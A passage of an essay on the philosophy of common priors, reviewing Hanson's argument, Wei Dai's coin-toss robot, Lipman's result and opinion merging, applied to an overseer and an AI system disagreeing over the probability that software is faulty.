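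Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior tracks the size of the universe, and that the other's does so only to the extent that it matches his. If they agree that nature could just as easily have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe, their priors must be the same. Ordinary genetic inheritance treats siblings symmetrically, so Hanson thinks it cannot justify one sibling being more optimistic than the other.

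His later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, frames the issue as whether people can "foresee to disagree". If two Bayesians share a prior, one cannot tell the other which way their estimates will differ and still expect the difference to remain, because the listener would correct for it. The overseer and the system have different priors, so the system could announce that the overseer's estimate will still be too low after A, and the overseer would have no reason to change it, because the overseer thinks the system's prior is wrong.

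The opposing view is that rationality requires only coherence. *Rationality of Belief* describes this minimalist position for utility, where the mathematics restricts the form of preferences but not their content, and so cannot show that failing to save for retirement is irrational. The position's defenders want to avoid endless arguments about what rationality is, and to rule out as little behaviour as possible. The same reasoning applied to priors would allow both 0.2 and 0.5, since each agent updates correctly and neither would accept a set of bets that was sure to lose. It would also answer Morris's question by letting probabilities be as personal as utilities.

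The post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* reviews more specific objections to Hanson. Wei Dai imagined a robot whose programmer tossed a coin to decide whether it would believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot breaks no law of probability, and Hanson's condition does not tell it what to believe instead. Hanson replied that he was proposing one constraint on rationality, not a procedure for becoming rational. The post agrees with Hanson that something seems wrong with the robot, but doubts that a condition on pre-priors can constrain an agent that has none. Another reply, which a comment attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that justification has to stop somewhere, so a prior's biased origin is not by itself a reason to give it up.

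Hanson's argument seems strongest when the difference comes from something like a random seed, because it is hard to see why a system that understood this should insist on its number. The argument has less force if the system reached 0.5 by training on thousands of reports of software failures. In that case the two have different information, and the overseer should ask for the reports. Even where the argument works, it gives no reason to favour the overseer's prior, which was also shaped by its history. It implies that the two should agree on a probability, but not whether that should be 0.2, 0.5 or something between.

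The same post notes that if two people differ only by chance, it seems reasonable for them to average their beliefs but not their values. An overseer who accepted this would have to separate the system's prior from its utility before averaging beliefs with it.

Asking the system about its beliefs would not show whether it shares the overseer's prior. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers agents whose priors give positive probability to the same states. For any finite number of levels of belief (what each agent believes, what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on), some other finite model with a common prior produces exactly the same beliefs at all those levels. The overseer's 0.2 and the system's 0.5 could therefore have come from one prior and different private information, however many such questions the overseer asked.

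The dispute may matter little in practice for software that arrives in large numbers. Kartik and colleagues cite a literature, begun by Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, showing that under general conditions Bayesians' opinions merge as shared evidence accumulates. If the overseer and the system disagree only about how often a supplier's software is faulty, a few hundred pieces with known outcomes should bring them close together. A new kind of software has no such record, so whoever decides whether to release it will rely largely on their prior.
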